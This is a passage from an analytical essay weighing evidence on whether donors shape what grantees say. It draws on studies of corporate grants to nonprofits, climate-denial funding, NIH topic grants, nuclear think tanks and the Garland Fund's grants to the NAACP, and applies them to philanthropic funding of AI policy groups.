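When the economists compared each pair with itself over time, the difference fell from 1.17 percentage points to 0.13. Nearly nine-tenths of the raw association therefore reflected lasting features of the pairs rather than the timing of grants. The remaining 0.13 points equal 76 per cent of the average rate, so a recent grant went with a rise from just under 2 in 1,000 to about 3 in 1,000.

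In their strictest model, Bertrand and colleagues allowed for years in which a company or nonprofit was unusually active, and the increase was still 46 per cent. So even if a nonprofit used a new grant to hire staff and commented more on everything, the extra comments fell disproportionately on rules that interested the donor. Grants made in the year after a comment had no such association with it. That counts against the idea that the grants merely marked a period when the two organizations had more in common, since such a period would often last into the following year.

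The evidence about what the nonprofits wrote is weaker. The economists compared the mix of words in each pair's comments, giving more weight to unusual words. After a grant, the two comments were more alike than that pair's average by 6.1 per cent of a standard deviation, which would move a typical pair from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of similarity. Even with some 71,000 pairs of comments, the result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a loose standard.

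They also counted negative words to see whether companies and grantees took the same tone towards a rule, and found no relationship between grants and similarity of tone. This makes it unlikely that companies were paying opponents who happened to use the same vocabulary. But this rather crude measure also gives no sign that grants brought a nonprofit's verdict on a rule closer to the company's. The study provides much stronger evidence that grants affect which rules nonprofits comment on than that they affect what nonprofits say.

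### Comments for sale or comments made affordable

Bertrand and colleagues offer two interpretations of their results. In the first, which they call "comments-for-sale", a nonprofit changes what it tells the agency in return for money. In the second, a company gives a grant to a nonprofit that already shares its view of a proposed rule, so that the nonprofit can comment. The nonprofit says what it believes, but it might not have commented without the grant.

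Outsiders can find it hard to tell which of these has happened. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which tries to improve access to housing and credit for poor and minority families. The next year both commented on a rule that would make lenders keep part of the risk on all but the safest mortgages, and both argued that a strict definition of a safe mortgage would stop some people from buying a home. Greenlining had its own reasons to say this, because the families it works for were the ones likely to be turned away.

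Another case looks more like a donor buying a change of position. Coca-Cola's foundation gave an unconditional $1 million to a national association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to describe the evidence as "unclear". Researchers would ideally check for such changes across thousands of groups, but an organization rarely comments twice on the same rule. As the closest substitute, Bertrand and colleagues compared companies and nonprofits of the same types writing to the same agency. The increase in similarity was then about half as large, and again significant only at the 10 per cent level.

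They point out that, under the second reading, a company would have to find a nonprofit that agreed with it about a particular rule just when the rule came up, even though the two agreed less at other times. That is possible, since large companies employ people in Washington to watch for such chances, but it is unlikely to be true of every grant in the data.

The second reading is also a problem, because an agency that sees a bank and a housing charity make the same argument will probably take the charity's comment as independent support. Bertrand and colleagues found that when a company's recent grantee also commented, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment, by about 16 per cent of a standard deviation. This held after they accounted for how much the company had spent on lobbying the agency.

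In the debate about AI funding, "comments for sale", where grantees change what they say in return for money, would be the most objectionable kind of influence. Under "comments made affordable", funders pick groups that already agree with them, as the funders' defenders say, and the grants help those groups comment. But this also filters which perspectives policymakers hear, so a defender who accepts this reading has conceded part of the critics' case.

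One result in the study is mildly reassuring about think tanks. Research and policy organizations commented more often than other nonprofits, but grants seemed to make less difference to them. Bertrand and colleagues call this finding marginally significant at best, so it is weak evidence.

### Comparisons between funded and unfunded groups

Foundations that give out of conviction resemble Good Ventures more than companies do. In *How the Political Economy of Knowledge Production Shapes Education Policy*, Reckhow, Tompkins-Stange and Galey-Horn (2021) studied the spread of the idea that governments should formally evaluate how well teachers teach. They analysed congressional testimony on teacher quality from 2003 to 2015 and drew on 60 interviews with people prominent in education policy. They found that witnesses from groups that had received philanthropic grants were more likely to support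 teacher evaluation.

All three positions on AI funding could explain this result. The foundations may have chosen groups that already favoured evaluation, the groups may have come to favour it because of the grants, or the grants may have made supporters prominent enough for a committee to invite them while equally informed sceptics were not invited. Committees also choose their own witnesses. If a chair who wanted teacher evaluation asked a well-known, well-funded think tank for names, grants and support would be linked at the hearing even if no grant had changed anyone's opinion.

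The Obama administration also gave states strong incentives to evaluate teachers, so a group might have adopted the idea because it was now federal policy, not because of a grant. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare groups that testified both before and after their first grant with unfunded groups that testified in the same years. Few organizations are likely to testify before Congress often enough for that.

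The best-known study of money and published arguments is about climate change. Justin Farrell, a sociologist at Yale, identified 164 organizations that disputed the scientific consensus on climate change and collected everything they had written on the subject from 1993 to 2013, a total of 40,785 texts with more than 39 million words. In *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change*, Farrell (2015) compared the themes of groups with and without corporate funding. Some themes became more common among the funded groups, including the claims that the climate changes in natural cycles and that carbon dioxide is beneficial. The unfunded groups never took up the carbon dioxide theme, according to Mother Jones' *Here’s a Look at the Memes That Climate Denialists Are Funding*.

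That difference is stronger evidence of donor influence than general agreement about climate policy would be, because it concerns a specific argument that some groups adopted and others with the same outlook did not. It could still result from selection, with donors who like the carbon dioxide argument seeking out groups that already make it. Groups that know one another could also spread the argument without a donor's help.

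A companion paper, *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement* (Farrell 2015), mapped the ties between these organizations through 4,556 people, such as shared board members. Farrell also recorded which groups had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family's foundations. The funded groups more often connected groups that had no direct link to each other. Their texts were also more similar to news coverage of climate change, even after he controlled for each group's type, age, assets and place in the network. However, being an advocacy group was associated with more than twice as large an increase in similarity as having this funding.

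Groups with any tie to ExxonMobil or the Kochs were more central, and the size of the donations made no difference. Farrell took such a tie as a sign that the group had entered a small circle of influence. If money simply bought results, larger donations should have bought more. The finding fits better with donors picking groups that were already well connected, or with a first grant working as an endorsement that brings invitations and contacts. Grant size was also a poor guide to agreement among AI policy groups.

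Farrell compared groups that had received money from the two donors with groups that had not. He did not compare each group's texts from before and after its first grant, and his statistical controls don't make up for that. Because all 164 organizations already disputed the science, the data also can't show whether money ever led a neutral group to do so. Similarly, a study that included only organizations worried about catastrophic AI risk could show which policies funded groups preferred, but not whether grants had led any group to take up the subject.

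*Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, a later study of the same movement, describes the earlier results on funding as correlations. It also tests whether particular claims are linked to the largest donors, including funds that conceal where their money comes from. So many funding records were missing that only 14 observations remained, too few to support a conclusion either way.

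*Where Ideology Meets Private Interest* (2024) found that foundations tended to give more money, and to give more often, to groups that shared a board member with them. This may reflect selection, because people fund organizations they know and trust, as Open Philanthropy did when it repeatedly backed Jason Matheny. It could also allow influence, because someone who sits on both boards is well placed to tell the grantee what the foundation would like.

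### The price of changing a scientist's topic

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied how much money it takes to get scientists to work on a different subject. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also holds competitions for money set aside for particular topics, such as brain tumours in children. In the competitions Myers examined, the NIH typically offered $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic.

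*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used scientists' decisions about whether to enter these competitions to estimate how much funding it takes to change the direction of their work. If a scientist whose earlier work is far from the topic applies only when the award is very large, the extra money gives a rough measure of the funding needed to draw them that far. Myers's own summary of the research, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), put the figure at roughly $4 million in expected funding for a 30 per cent change in a scientist's work, measured by how much a new project differs from the old ones. Changes of that size are common, but the sum is well above what the NIH pays under any of its usual grants.

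Most applicants therefore already worked on closely related topics. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) found that both the amount of money and the fit with earlier work affected who applied, but fit mattered far more. Being among the 1 per cent of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A funder that announces a topic will mostly hear from people who already work on it, even if it doesn't want to exclude anyone else.

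Myers also tested how winning a grant affects scientists' research. Scientists with equally good proposals sometimes had different chances of success because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget, so comparing them is close to comparing winners and losers chosen at random. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had wanted. Both differences faded after four to five years.

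This is the strongest evidence in the four studies that a grant can change what its recipient works on, because the comparison largely removes the effect of the funder's judgement about who deserved the money. It is also good evidence for the defenders' view that funders mostly choose grantees who already work on the subjects they want studied, since paying researchers to change subjects is so expensive. A funder that wants more research on a subject will usually find it cheaper to support people already working on it.

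The $4 million figure does not apply to think tanks. A biomedical scientist who changes subject may need new equipment, new staff and years of training, and most of a grant goes on running the laboratory. An analyst who has written about export controls on missile parts can probably write something useful about chips after a few months of reading. A first grant at the top of Coefficient Giving's usual range is also $4 million, spread over two years, but it can pay for a whole team of analysts.

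A think tank can also change its agenda by hiring new people, without persuading its existing staff to change theirs. If it has ten researchers on defence and a grant pays for five more on AI, a third of its researchers now work on AI. Moving young people into a field costs even less, because they have no established subject to give up. A fellowship that pays a salary to a computer science graduate at 23 may redirect their career.

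The fading effect may not apply to AI groups either. The grant winners Myers studied gradually returned to their earlier subjects after the funding ended. An organization that depends on renewed grants has no such period without funding, and a group founded to work on catastrophic AI risk has no earlier subject to return to.

### Corporate donors and AI philanthropists

The companies in *Hall of Mirrors* stood to gain or lose profits from particular rules, often within a year or two. A bank that wants a looser mortgage rule needs a housing charity's support before the comment period closes, and may lose interest after that. Coefficient Giving has a long-standing conviction about catastrophic risk, and it can wait ten years for a fellow it funds to reach a senior post. It has less reason than a bank to care about any single comment on a rule.

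A donor motivated by conviction may be no easier for a grantee to disagree with than one motivated by money. A bank loses some money when a rule goes against it, but a philanthropist who believes the wrong policy could end in human extinction may find a dissenting grantee much harder to tolerate. In the education study, the grants were philanthropic, and the funded witnesses still leaned towards one policy.

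Bertrand and colleagues could detect an effect because companies started and stopped giving, often to the same nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET, by contrast, were meant to cover every year from its founding through 2025. Comparing CSET with itself over time would therefore treat all its agreement with the funder as a fixed similarity between the two, including any that the money had produced. Steady funding over many years may also have produced some of the agreement in the corporate data, so the fall from 1.17 points to 0.13 doesn't prove that nine-tenths of that agreement was unrelated to money.

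The companies' foundations also gave on a smaller scale, averaging $9 million a year each across all their grantees, for causes from the arts to sport. Open Philanthropy gave CSET alone more than that in a single grant in August 2021. The corporate data could therefore understate the effects of funding on AI groups that depend on one donor.

However, much of the harm that worried Bertrand and colleagues came from concealment, because regulators had no easy way to learn that a charity's comment followed a gift from the company whose view it supported. Good Ventures publishes many of its grants, and an official who wants to know who funds a think tank's AI work can often find out in a few minutes, though it is unclear how many officials check.

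The findings on corporate donors will apply more closely to AI policy groups if more of their funding comes from people and foundations with large holdings in OpenAI or Anthropic.

### A test using comments on federal AI policy

Researchers could run a similar test on AI groups using the responses to the White House's 2025 request for comments on its AI Action Plan. Federal agencies also asked for comments on AI policy in 2023, and many groups probably responded both times. The Institute for Progress's database of 721 organizations would save a good deal of work on the 2025 responses, but the institute is itself a grantee, so someone else should check its classifications.

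The first step would be to match every organization with public grant records and note when each funder first gave it money. Readers who did not know which groups had funding would then give each answer one score for the subjects it raised and another for the policies it supported. The scores would be separate because the corporate study found a clearer effect on subjects than on positions.

To calculate the scores, researchers also need a text from the donor for comparison. Bertrand and colleagues could compare a nonprofit's comment with the company's own, but a foundation may not submit one. For Open Philanthropy, researchers could use Muehlhauser's 2023 list, although some of the ideas on it may have come from grantees. For the Ford Foundation, they could use its published priorities on rights, work and corporate power.

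The main comparison would set groups that received their first grant from a funder after the 2023 comments and before the 2025 ones against unfunded groups of similar size and type. Groups first funded after March 2025 would be a better comparison group than the unfunded ones, because the funder eventually chose them too. Each position predicts a different pattern.

| Comparison | If grants change what groups say | If funders pick groups that already agree | If refusals shape the field |
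|---|---|---|---|
| Change from 2023 to 2025 among newly funded groups and similar unfunded ones | Funded groups move closer to the funder | Both change by about the same amount | Both may move closer in the hope of a grant |
| Groups first funded after March 2025 | No special closeness to the funder before the grant | Close to the funder in both 2023 and 2025 | Closer in 2025 than in 2023, ahead of the grant |
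| Groups that answered in 2023 but not in 2025 | No clear prediction | As many funded as unfunded | Mostly groups the funder turned down |
| Groups whose grants ended | Some drift back to earlier views | No change | Some close or fall silent |

More than one prediction could be right. A funder might mostly pick groups that agree with it, nudge a few others toward its views, and leave some critics without the money to respond.

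Comparing grantees' answers with a second funder's priorities would help distinguish a donor's effect from a general trend. If Open Philanthropy's new grantees moved equally towards its priorities and Ford's, they were probably writing longer and more detailed answers. The grant would be a better explanation if they moved only towards Open Philanthropy's. Running the same test on Ford's grantees would show whether any effect was specific to one funder or common to foundations.

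The greatest difficulty is the small number of organizations. Suppose researchers find 40 newly funded groups and 40 similar unfunded ones. Among the funded groups, 20 discuss frontier risk in 2023. By 2025, another 10 have started and 2 have stopped, for a total of 28. Among the unfunded groups, 8 discuss it in 2023. By 2025, another 8 have started and 2 have stopped, for a total of 14.

| Groups that raise frontier risk | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
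|---|---|---|---|
| Newly funded | 20 of 40 (50%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | +20 points |
| Unfunded | 8 of 40 (20%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | +15 points |

Of the 35-point gap between the two sets of groups in 2025, 30 points existed before the grants. The funded groups moved only 5 points more than the others, a difference of two organizations. With samples this small, chance alone could easily produce a 20-point difference. To distinguish a true 5-point effect from chance, researchers would need about 750 groups on each side, more than the Institute for Progress's entire database.

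Researchers could detect smaller changes by scoring groups on dozens of recommendations instead of asking a yes-or-no question about frontier risk. They could also add responses to Congress, state legislatures and foreign governments, so that each group appears many times. But even with these additions, the test could probably detect only a fairly large effect. Finding none would suggest that grants had not transformed what groups recommend, but it would not rule out a smaller influence.

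Hidden funding would make a real effect look smaller than it was. The comparison might count a group that receives a philanthropist's money through a donor-advised fund as unfunded, and any shift in that group's views would then count as part of the general trend. The comparison would also miss any change a group made before the 2023 comments in the hope of a grant.

The test would also leave out some of the organizations that matter most. Horizon does not advocate policies the way a think tank does, and its fellows' contributions to a senator's bill never appear in a public comment under their names. A think tank that a funder helped create after the 2023 comments would have no comment from that year to compare with later ones. A group that never opened for lack of money would not appear in the data at all, though the idea that funders shape the field by refusing grants is largely about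 such groups.

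## What interviews and archives show about how donors influence grantees

Comparing a group's public comments over time may show that it changed its position, but not why. To learn why, researchers have to interview the people involved or read their letters. They have done this for nuclear weapons policy and the early civil rights movement. In both cases, some of the best evidence is what people said privately and would never have put in an annual report.

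### Nuclear weapons think tanks

Many scholars suspect that think tanks stick to safe opinions about nuclear weapons partly because of who funds them. To investigate this, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022), in *No such thing as a free donation?*, checked the donors of 45 leading foreign policy and defence think tanks, including RAND. They looked for money from companies that build or maintain nuclear weapons and from 39 governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, whether with their own weapons or an ally's.

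They report that every think tank in the sample had taken such money, with 58 per cent listing companies, 91 per cent listing governments and 56 per cent listing both. Those percentages account for only about 42 of the 45 think tanks, so "nearly every" would be safer. The definition is also broad, because the 39 governments include all the members of NATO at the time. A small grant from Norway's foreign ministry therefore counts the same as a large one from Lockheed Martin. The donor lists also don't show whether the money reached the people who write about nuclear weapons. The survey establishes that these donors had the opportunity to influence think tanks, but not that they did so.

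Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts in 2020 and 2021. They also interviewed four people who managed grants, two for governments, one for an arms company and one for a foundation. They drew on these interviews and earlier research to identify three ways donors affect what think tanks produce.

The bluntest form of influence is censorship, which seems to be rare. A former senior researcher at one of the top think tanks said that a director had cancelled the researcher's entire project and blamed pressure from its main funder. The researcher resigned. The same donor had earlier got the think tank to call off a long-planned event. Another interviewee had worked for a think tank that closed when its biggest donor, a government under an ally's nuclear protection, suddenly stopped funding it. The think tank had been questioning orthodox views on deterrence,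 and the interviewee later gathered from former ministry staff that this had embarrassed the government. Both accounts are partly second-hand, and the director in the first may have wanted to end the project for other reasons and used the donor as an excuse.

Self-censorship is much more common. All but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to it, and one said they avoided topics that donors or managers would dislike "all the time". Analysts sometimes softened their language or conclusions, but more often they avoided a subject entirely. Even a small donor could have this effect, because a think tank may need a modest grant to produce a report or keep a member of staff.

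Two of the grant managers described the same thing from the donor's side. The one at the arms company reported not being that interested in recipients' research, and said the company hoped they would think twice before contradicting its interests. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said the ministry's main deterrent was that it could refuse them money in future. These admissions are probably the best evidence in the study, since neither manager had an obvious reason to invent something so unflattering.

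Egeland and Pelopidas think perspective filtering matters most. The foreign ministry, for example, had for several years funded cautious "step-by-step" arms control thinkers and avoided funding work on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. This would have made it harder for the treaty's supporters to find paid work, without anyone having to change their mind. Donors can also filter perspectives by leaving a field. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of only two large foundations in the field, announced that it would stop funding nuclear policy work. Egeland and Pelopidas expected this to increase the relative influence of arms companies and governments without either having to spend more.

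Interviews are a weak way to measure filtering, however. Each of the nine analysts had worked at a think tank in the survey, so the sample left out anyone who never got such a job. The argument depends mostly on how much more money there is for supporters of deterrence than for its critics, and on interviewees' sense of which projects were hopeless. Egeland and Pelopidas say their evidence makes the idea plausible but does not prove it.

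The interviewees disagreed about whether having many donors, a safeguard that AI policy groups rely on, gives analysts more freedom. One thought it did. Another thought it made things worse, because analysts had to weaken their arguments until no donor would object. An analyst at a think tank with close ties to its main funder felt somewhat protected because the funder could not easily withdraw its money. If that experience is typical, a long grant that is hard to cancel may protect researchers better than having many donors.

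Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed only thirteen people, found some of them through other interviewees, and did not intend the sample to be representative. People with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk. Because the interviewees spoke anonymously, nobody can ask the donors for their side.

The study's donors also differ from those in AI policy. They had a stake in keeping things as they were, and the study left out donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons, whose money seemed tiny by comparison. Much of the philanthropic money in AI policy comes from people who want governments to do something new. The rate of self-censorship in this sample, roughly eight in ten, may therefore not apply to AI policy analysts. But self-censorship requires only a donor with known views and a grant that may not be renewed, and many AI policy groups have both.

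### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

The second case is far better documented. In 1922 Charles Garland, who objected to inherited wealth, put about $1 million into the American Fund for Public Service, a foundation usually known as the Garland Fund. Roger Baldwin, the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, assembled a board of left-wing activists to give the money away. One of their first grants went to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) for its campaign against lynching. In 1930 the Fund approved $100,000 for NAACP lawsuits against racial discrimination. That campaign led in stages to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated schools.

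Megan Ming Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, argues that the Garland Fund moved the NAACP away from racial violence, the issue its leaders thought most urgent, and towards education. Historians had usually described the two organizations as partners. Francis calls the shift "movement capture", meaning that a funder uses its financial leverage to shape an organization's decisions. She expects capture to happen most when an organization is young or short of money and has few other funders.

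Her evidence starts with what the NAACP cared about before the grant. She read the minutes of its board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often the board discussed labour, education, voting and racial violence. Racial violence came up most often every year until 1931, after which discussion of education rose sharply. She also found a 1924 memo by James Weldon Johnson, who ran the NAACP and was the only Black member of the Fund's board. Baldwin had asked him how the Fund could best help Black Americans. Johnson made five recommendations, with the campaign against lynching first and a fair share of public school money last.

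Garland had told the Fund's directors not to try to control the policies of the groups they supported. But in May 1929, after the treasurer, Morris Ernst, complained that hardly any project excited the board, the Fund stopped accepting applications and began to design projects through its own committees. That October, one committee proposed giving the NAACP about $300,000 to fight for equal rights in schools, voting, railways and juries. The plan set aside $10,000 for work on lynching, the smallest item in the budget. The $100,000 version that the board approved in 1930 covered schools, railway cars, juries and housing, and dropped the work on lynching.

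Letters from March 1930 show how the final plan took shape. Ernst scolded Walter White of the NAACP for being slow with cost estimates. White privately asked Johnson what to do, because the Fund already had the figures. Johnson replied that Ernst seemed to want the "legalistic" plans included, "but you ought to make ours". White then asked Ernst exactly what he wanted, and two weeks later sent a memo that followed Ernst's suggestions, adding that he had "no pride of authorship".

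Francis interprets White's slowness as quiet resistance and concludes that Ernst, not White, was responsible for the focus on education. The letters are good evidence that an officer of the Fund shaped a document that later historians took to be the NAACP's own plan. But the passages she quotes mention neither schools nor lynching. White's examples are lawsuits the NAACP could begin at once, including one about a primary election in Virginia. The letters clearly show that Ernst wanted detailed plans for litigation, but not that he wanted those plans to focus on schools.

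It is also hard to interpret why education came up more often in the minutes after 1931. Once the NAACP had a large grant for lawsuits about schools, its board had to discuss those lawsuits, whether or not it had wanted to work on education.

### Witt's reply

John Fabian Witt, a legal historian at Yale, thought Francis had the relationship largely backwards, and the two debated it in a joint article. According to the article's summary, which Dan Ernst (2020) reprinted in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*, Witt thought the NAACP's leaders had "subtly coopted" the Fund's money for an agenda they already had.

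Witt (2020) presents many of the documents behind this view in draft chapters of a book. The documents show that the NAACP was interested in schools before the Fund existed. The NAACP's 1909 founding platform demanded a complete education for Black Americans. In February 1923, its board set up a committee on southern schools at the suggestion of W. E. B. Du Bois, the editor of its magazine.

The Fund, meanwhile, refused grants for children's education as a matter of policy. When Du Bois asked for $5,000 in November 1924 to study Black schools in the South, Baldwin told him that the subject was "a little out of our field" and tried to get richer foundations to pay instead. Johnson lobbied for the study from inside the Fund. He and Du Bois persuaded the directors, whose main interest was organized labour, to support it by arguing that Black workers would be hard to organize if they had never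 had a decent school. The Fund approved the grant in May 1925.

Witt also suggests that a fall in lynchings gave the NAACP a reason to look beyond them. The NAACP counted 61 lynchings in 1922 and 28 in 1923, and Johnson credited the decline to the publicity campaign that the Fund had helped pay for. By 1926 the NAACP had decided not to spend all of the Fund's anti-lynching money and had put the rest into savings. If the Fund had been pulling the NAACP away from its work on lynching, the NAACP would probably not have left money for that work unspent. But the money may have been hard to use because the anti-lynching bill in Congress had failed.

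Much of the dispute is about documents that both historians had read.

| Document | Francis's reading | Witt's reading |
|---|---|---|
| NAACP board minutes | Racial violence was the main subject every year until 1931 | The board made schools part of its campaign in 1923 |
| Johnson's 1924 advice to the Fund | Johnson put lynching first, and the Fund did not follow his plan | Schools were an afterthought, but Johnson soon tried a new approach |
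| Baldwin's memo of December 1924 | The Fund preferred educational work to protecting minorities | Baldwin doubted that children's education was the Fund's business |
| Du Bois's study of southern schools | It did not lead the NAACP to want a full campaign | The NAACP brought the subject to a reluctant Fund |

The disagreement about Baldwin's memo is partly about what "education" meant. The Fund's directors used the word for research, workers' classes and political publicity as well as for schools. Johnson called the newspaper advertisements against lynching an "educational campaign". A preference for educational work in this broad sense is weak evidence that the Fund wanted lawsuits over segregated schools, so Witt seems to have the stronger argument on this point.

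But his documents do not rule out influence by the Fund. In May 1924 the NAACP's chair, Mary White Ovington, urged the Fund to help "the persecuted group to carry out its own plans". Baldwin, who had already voted against a second grant for the campaign against lynching, voted against her request and persuaded the board to block it. Six months later Du Bois applied for money to study schools, and he and Johnson presented the study as a way to help the labour movement. After the Fund refused what they wanted most, the NAACP's leaders proposed something it might like better.

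That was probably influence, but it was less clearly movement capture, since the Fund had not asked for a study of schools and nearly turned it down. Du Bois had been writing about Black schools since 1901 and might have studied them again anyway, though he would have struggled to find the money. Johnson told Baldwin that the large foundations would not give Du Bois even "ten dollars to do anything".

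### The vote in 1930

Witt published the finished book, *The Radical Fund*, in 2025, and the law blog Balkinization (2025) collected fifteen posts about it. *The Power to Decide* (Weinrib, 2025), the most useful of these posts for this question, describes how close the Fund came to refusing the $100,000 grant. The other directors were evenly divided, and Johnson had the deciding vote. No formal rule required him to step aside, and he stayed. The board's left wing repeatedly proposed other uses for the money and lost each vote six to five.

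The head of the NAACP therefore cast the vote that secured the grant, and Baldwin, the Fund's most influential director, voted against it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rich outsiders simply forced a plan on the NAACP.

Johnson's vote is weaker evidence of his preferences, though, because he was choosing between $100,000 for lawsuits in four areas and no large grant. A director who would rather have had the money for a campaign against lynching would have voted the same way. Johnson had also served on the committee that wrote the plan, along with Ernst and one other director, so he had some say in it. Only drafts or notes from the committee's meetings could show how much he shaped it.

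Neither side planned for the campaign to focus only on education. After the stock market crash, the Fund could no longer pay what it had promised. By 1933 its committee had cut the four areas to two, education and transport, and asked for $20,000, but the board approved only $10,000. White protested that the plan now left out issues the NAACP cared about. In 1934 the NAACP's new full-time lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, decided that $10,000 was too little for a national campaign on both subjects and recommended concentrating on education. These facts, which come from Francis, somewhat weaken her case because the NAACP's own lawyer made the last choice, although the list he chose from no longer included lynching.

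The Fund also affected the NAACP's methods, which a funder can change without changing the issues a group works on. According to Weinrib, the Fund's priorities steered Nathan Margold, the lawyer who planned the campaign, towards attacking the power of the officials who ran segregated schools and elections.

Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, recalled his earlier claim that the NAACP had coopted the Fund but said he now saw "mutual remaking" instead. Black organizations learned from union organizers, and the unions learned how much the racism of white unions stood in their way. In *A Lightning Strike of a Lineage*, Bhargava similarly thinks that both the capture Francis describes and the cooptation Witt described seem to have happened. Bhargava runs a large foundation and has written with Francis.

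They are probably right, but "mutual remaking" could describe almost any long relationship between a funder and a grantee. The phrase doesn't identify which changes the NAACP would have refused if it could have afforded to. ZNetwork's *A review of The Radical Fund* quotes the book as saying that the money "allowed its directors to put issues on the political agenda". Johnson was one of those directors, so Francis and Witt could both accept that sentence and still disagree about whose issues they were.

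### Asking the same questions of an AI policy group

The conclusion drawn from the NAACP case depends on what the organization wanted before it dealt with the funder, what other money it could have found, and who first proposed the change. Outsiders can seldom establish any of these facts for an AI policy group, but they can identify which records would help.

The best evidence of what a group wanted is something it wrote for itself. Johnson's 1924 memo is weaker evidence than the NAACP's minutes because he was writing to a funder and may have left out requests he thought hopeless. For an AI think tank, the equivalent would be board papers and draft budgets written before it first spoke to the funder. A grant proposal would be a poor substitute because the think tank may have revised it after talking to the funder's staff.

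A list of past donors does not show what other money a group could have had. According to Francis, no foundation supported the NAACP before the Garland Fund did, and no individual had given it $1,000 or more, while the more moderate National Urban League had money from five foundations. But the NAACP also had money from its members. Witt puts the Fund's grants in 1923 at about 10 per cent of the NAACP's budget, which implies a budget of roughly $50,000. The NAACP could probably have survived without the Fund, but it could hardly have paid for a $100,000 campaign, about twice its 1923 budget.

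An AI policy group may likewise have enough money to continue its current work but depend on one donor for anything new. To judge this, a researcher would need records of the group's reserves, its unspent project money, and its applications to other funders and their replies, including refusals, which AI funders seldom explain. If a group still had $300,000 for work on hiring discrimination when it turned to chip security, a lack of money for its old subject was probably not the reason.

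Researchers have the most difficulty establishing who proposed a change when the same people work for both funders and grantees. Du Bois proposed the study of schools, a Fund committee that included Johnson proposed the lawsuits, Ernst pressed for the details and Houston chose education. Johnson worked on both sides, so counting him only as a funder or only as a grantee would be misleading. Remco Zwetsloot of Horizon and Caleb Watney of Coefficient have likewise worked on both sides of AI policy grants. In such cases, a researcher would need dated drafts and call notes that show who suggested each change.

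Suppose a think tank's plan for the year, written in January, puts AI in hiring first and chip security fourth. In March its director has a call with a programme officer, and in May she applies for a grant to work on chips. The public would see only the grant and, later, the reports on chips. The private records could point to quite different explanations:

- The officer's notes say that the funder will renew the think tank's other grant only if it takes up chips. This would be movement capture.
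- The director tells her deputy after the call that chips are the only subject on the list this funder is likely to support. This would be influence, even if the officer never suggested a topic.
- A chip specialist joined in February and persuaded the staff to change the plan before anyone spoke to the funder. The grant would then have followed the change, unless the think tank hired the specialist in the hope of attracting it.

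The researcher would need files from both organizations. White's letters to Ernst are impatient but cooperative, and someone who read only those might think the two men were merely sorting out details. White's private exchange with Johnson shows that the NAACP's leaders distinguished between Ernst's plans and their own. If Coefficient opened all its grant files, they would contain many letters between grantees and Coefficient but probably very few private exchanges among a grantee's leaders.

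Historians could read the NAACP's and the Fund's papers only because both organizations kept them and archives later opened them. Much of the communication between programme officers and think tank directors today probably happens in calls and chat messages that nobody will keep. Confidential interviews could recover some of it while people still remember, and former employees would be especially useful because they no longer depend on the grants. Interviewers would learn more by asking people which project they last dropped and what they told colleagues at the time than by asking whether donors influence them.
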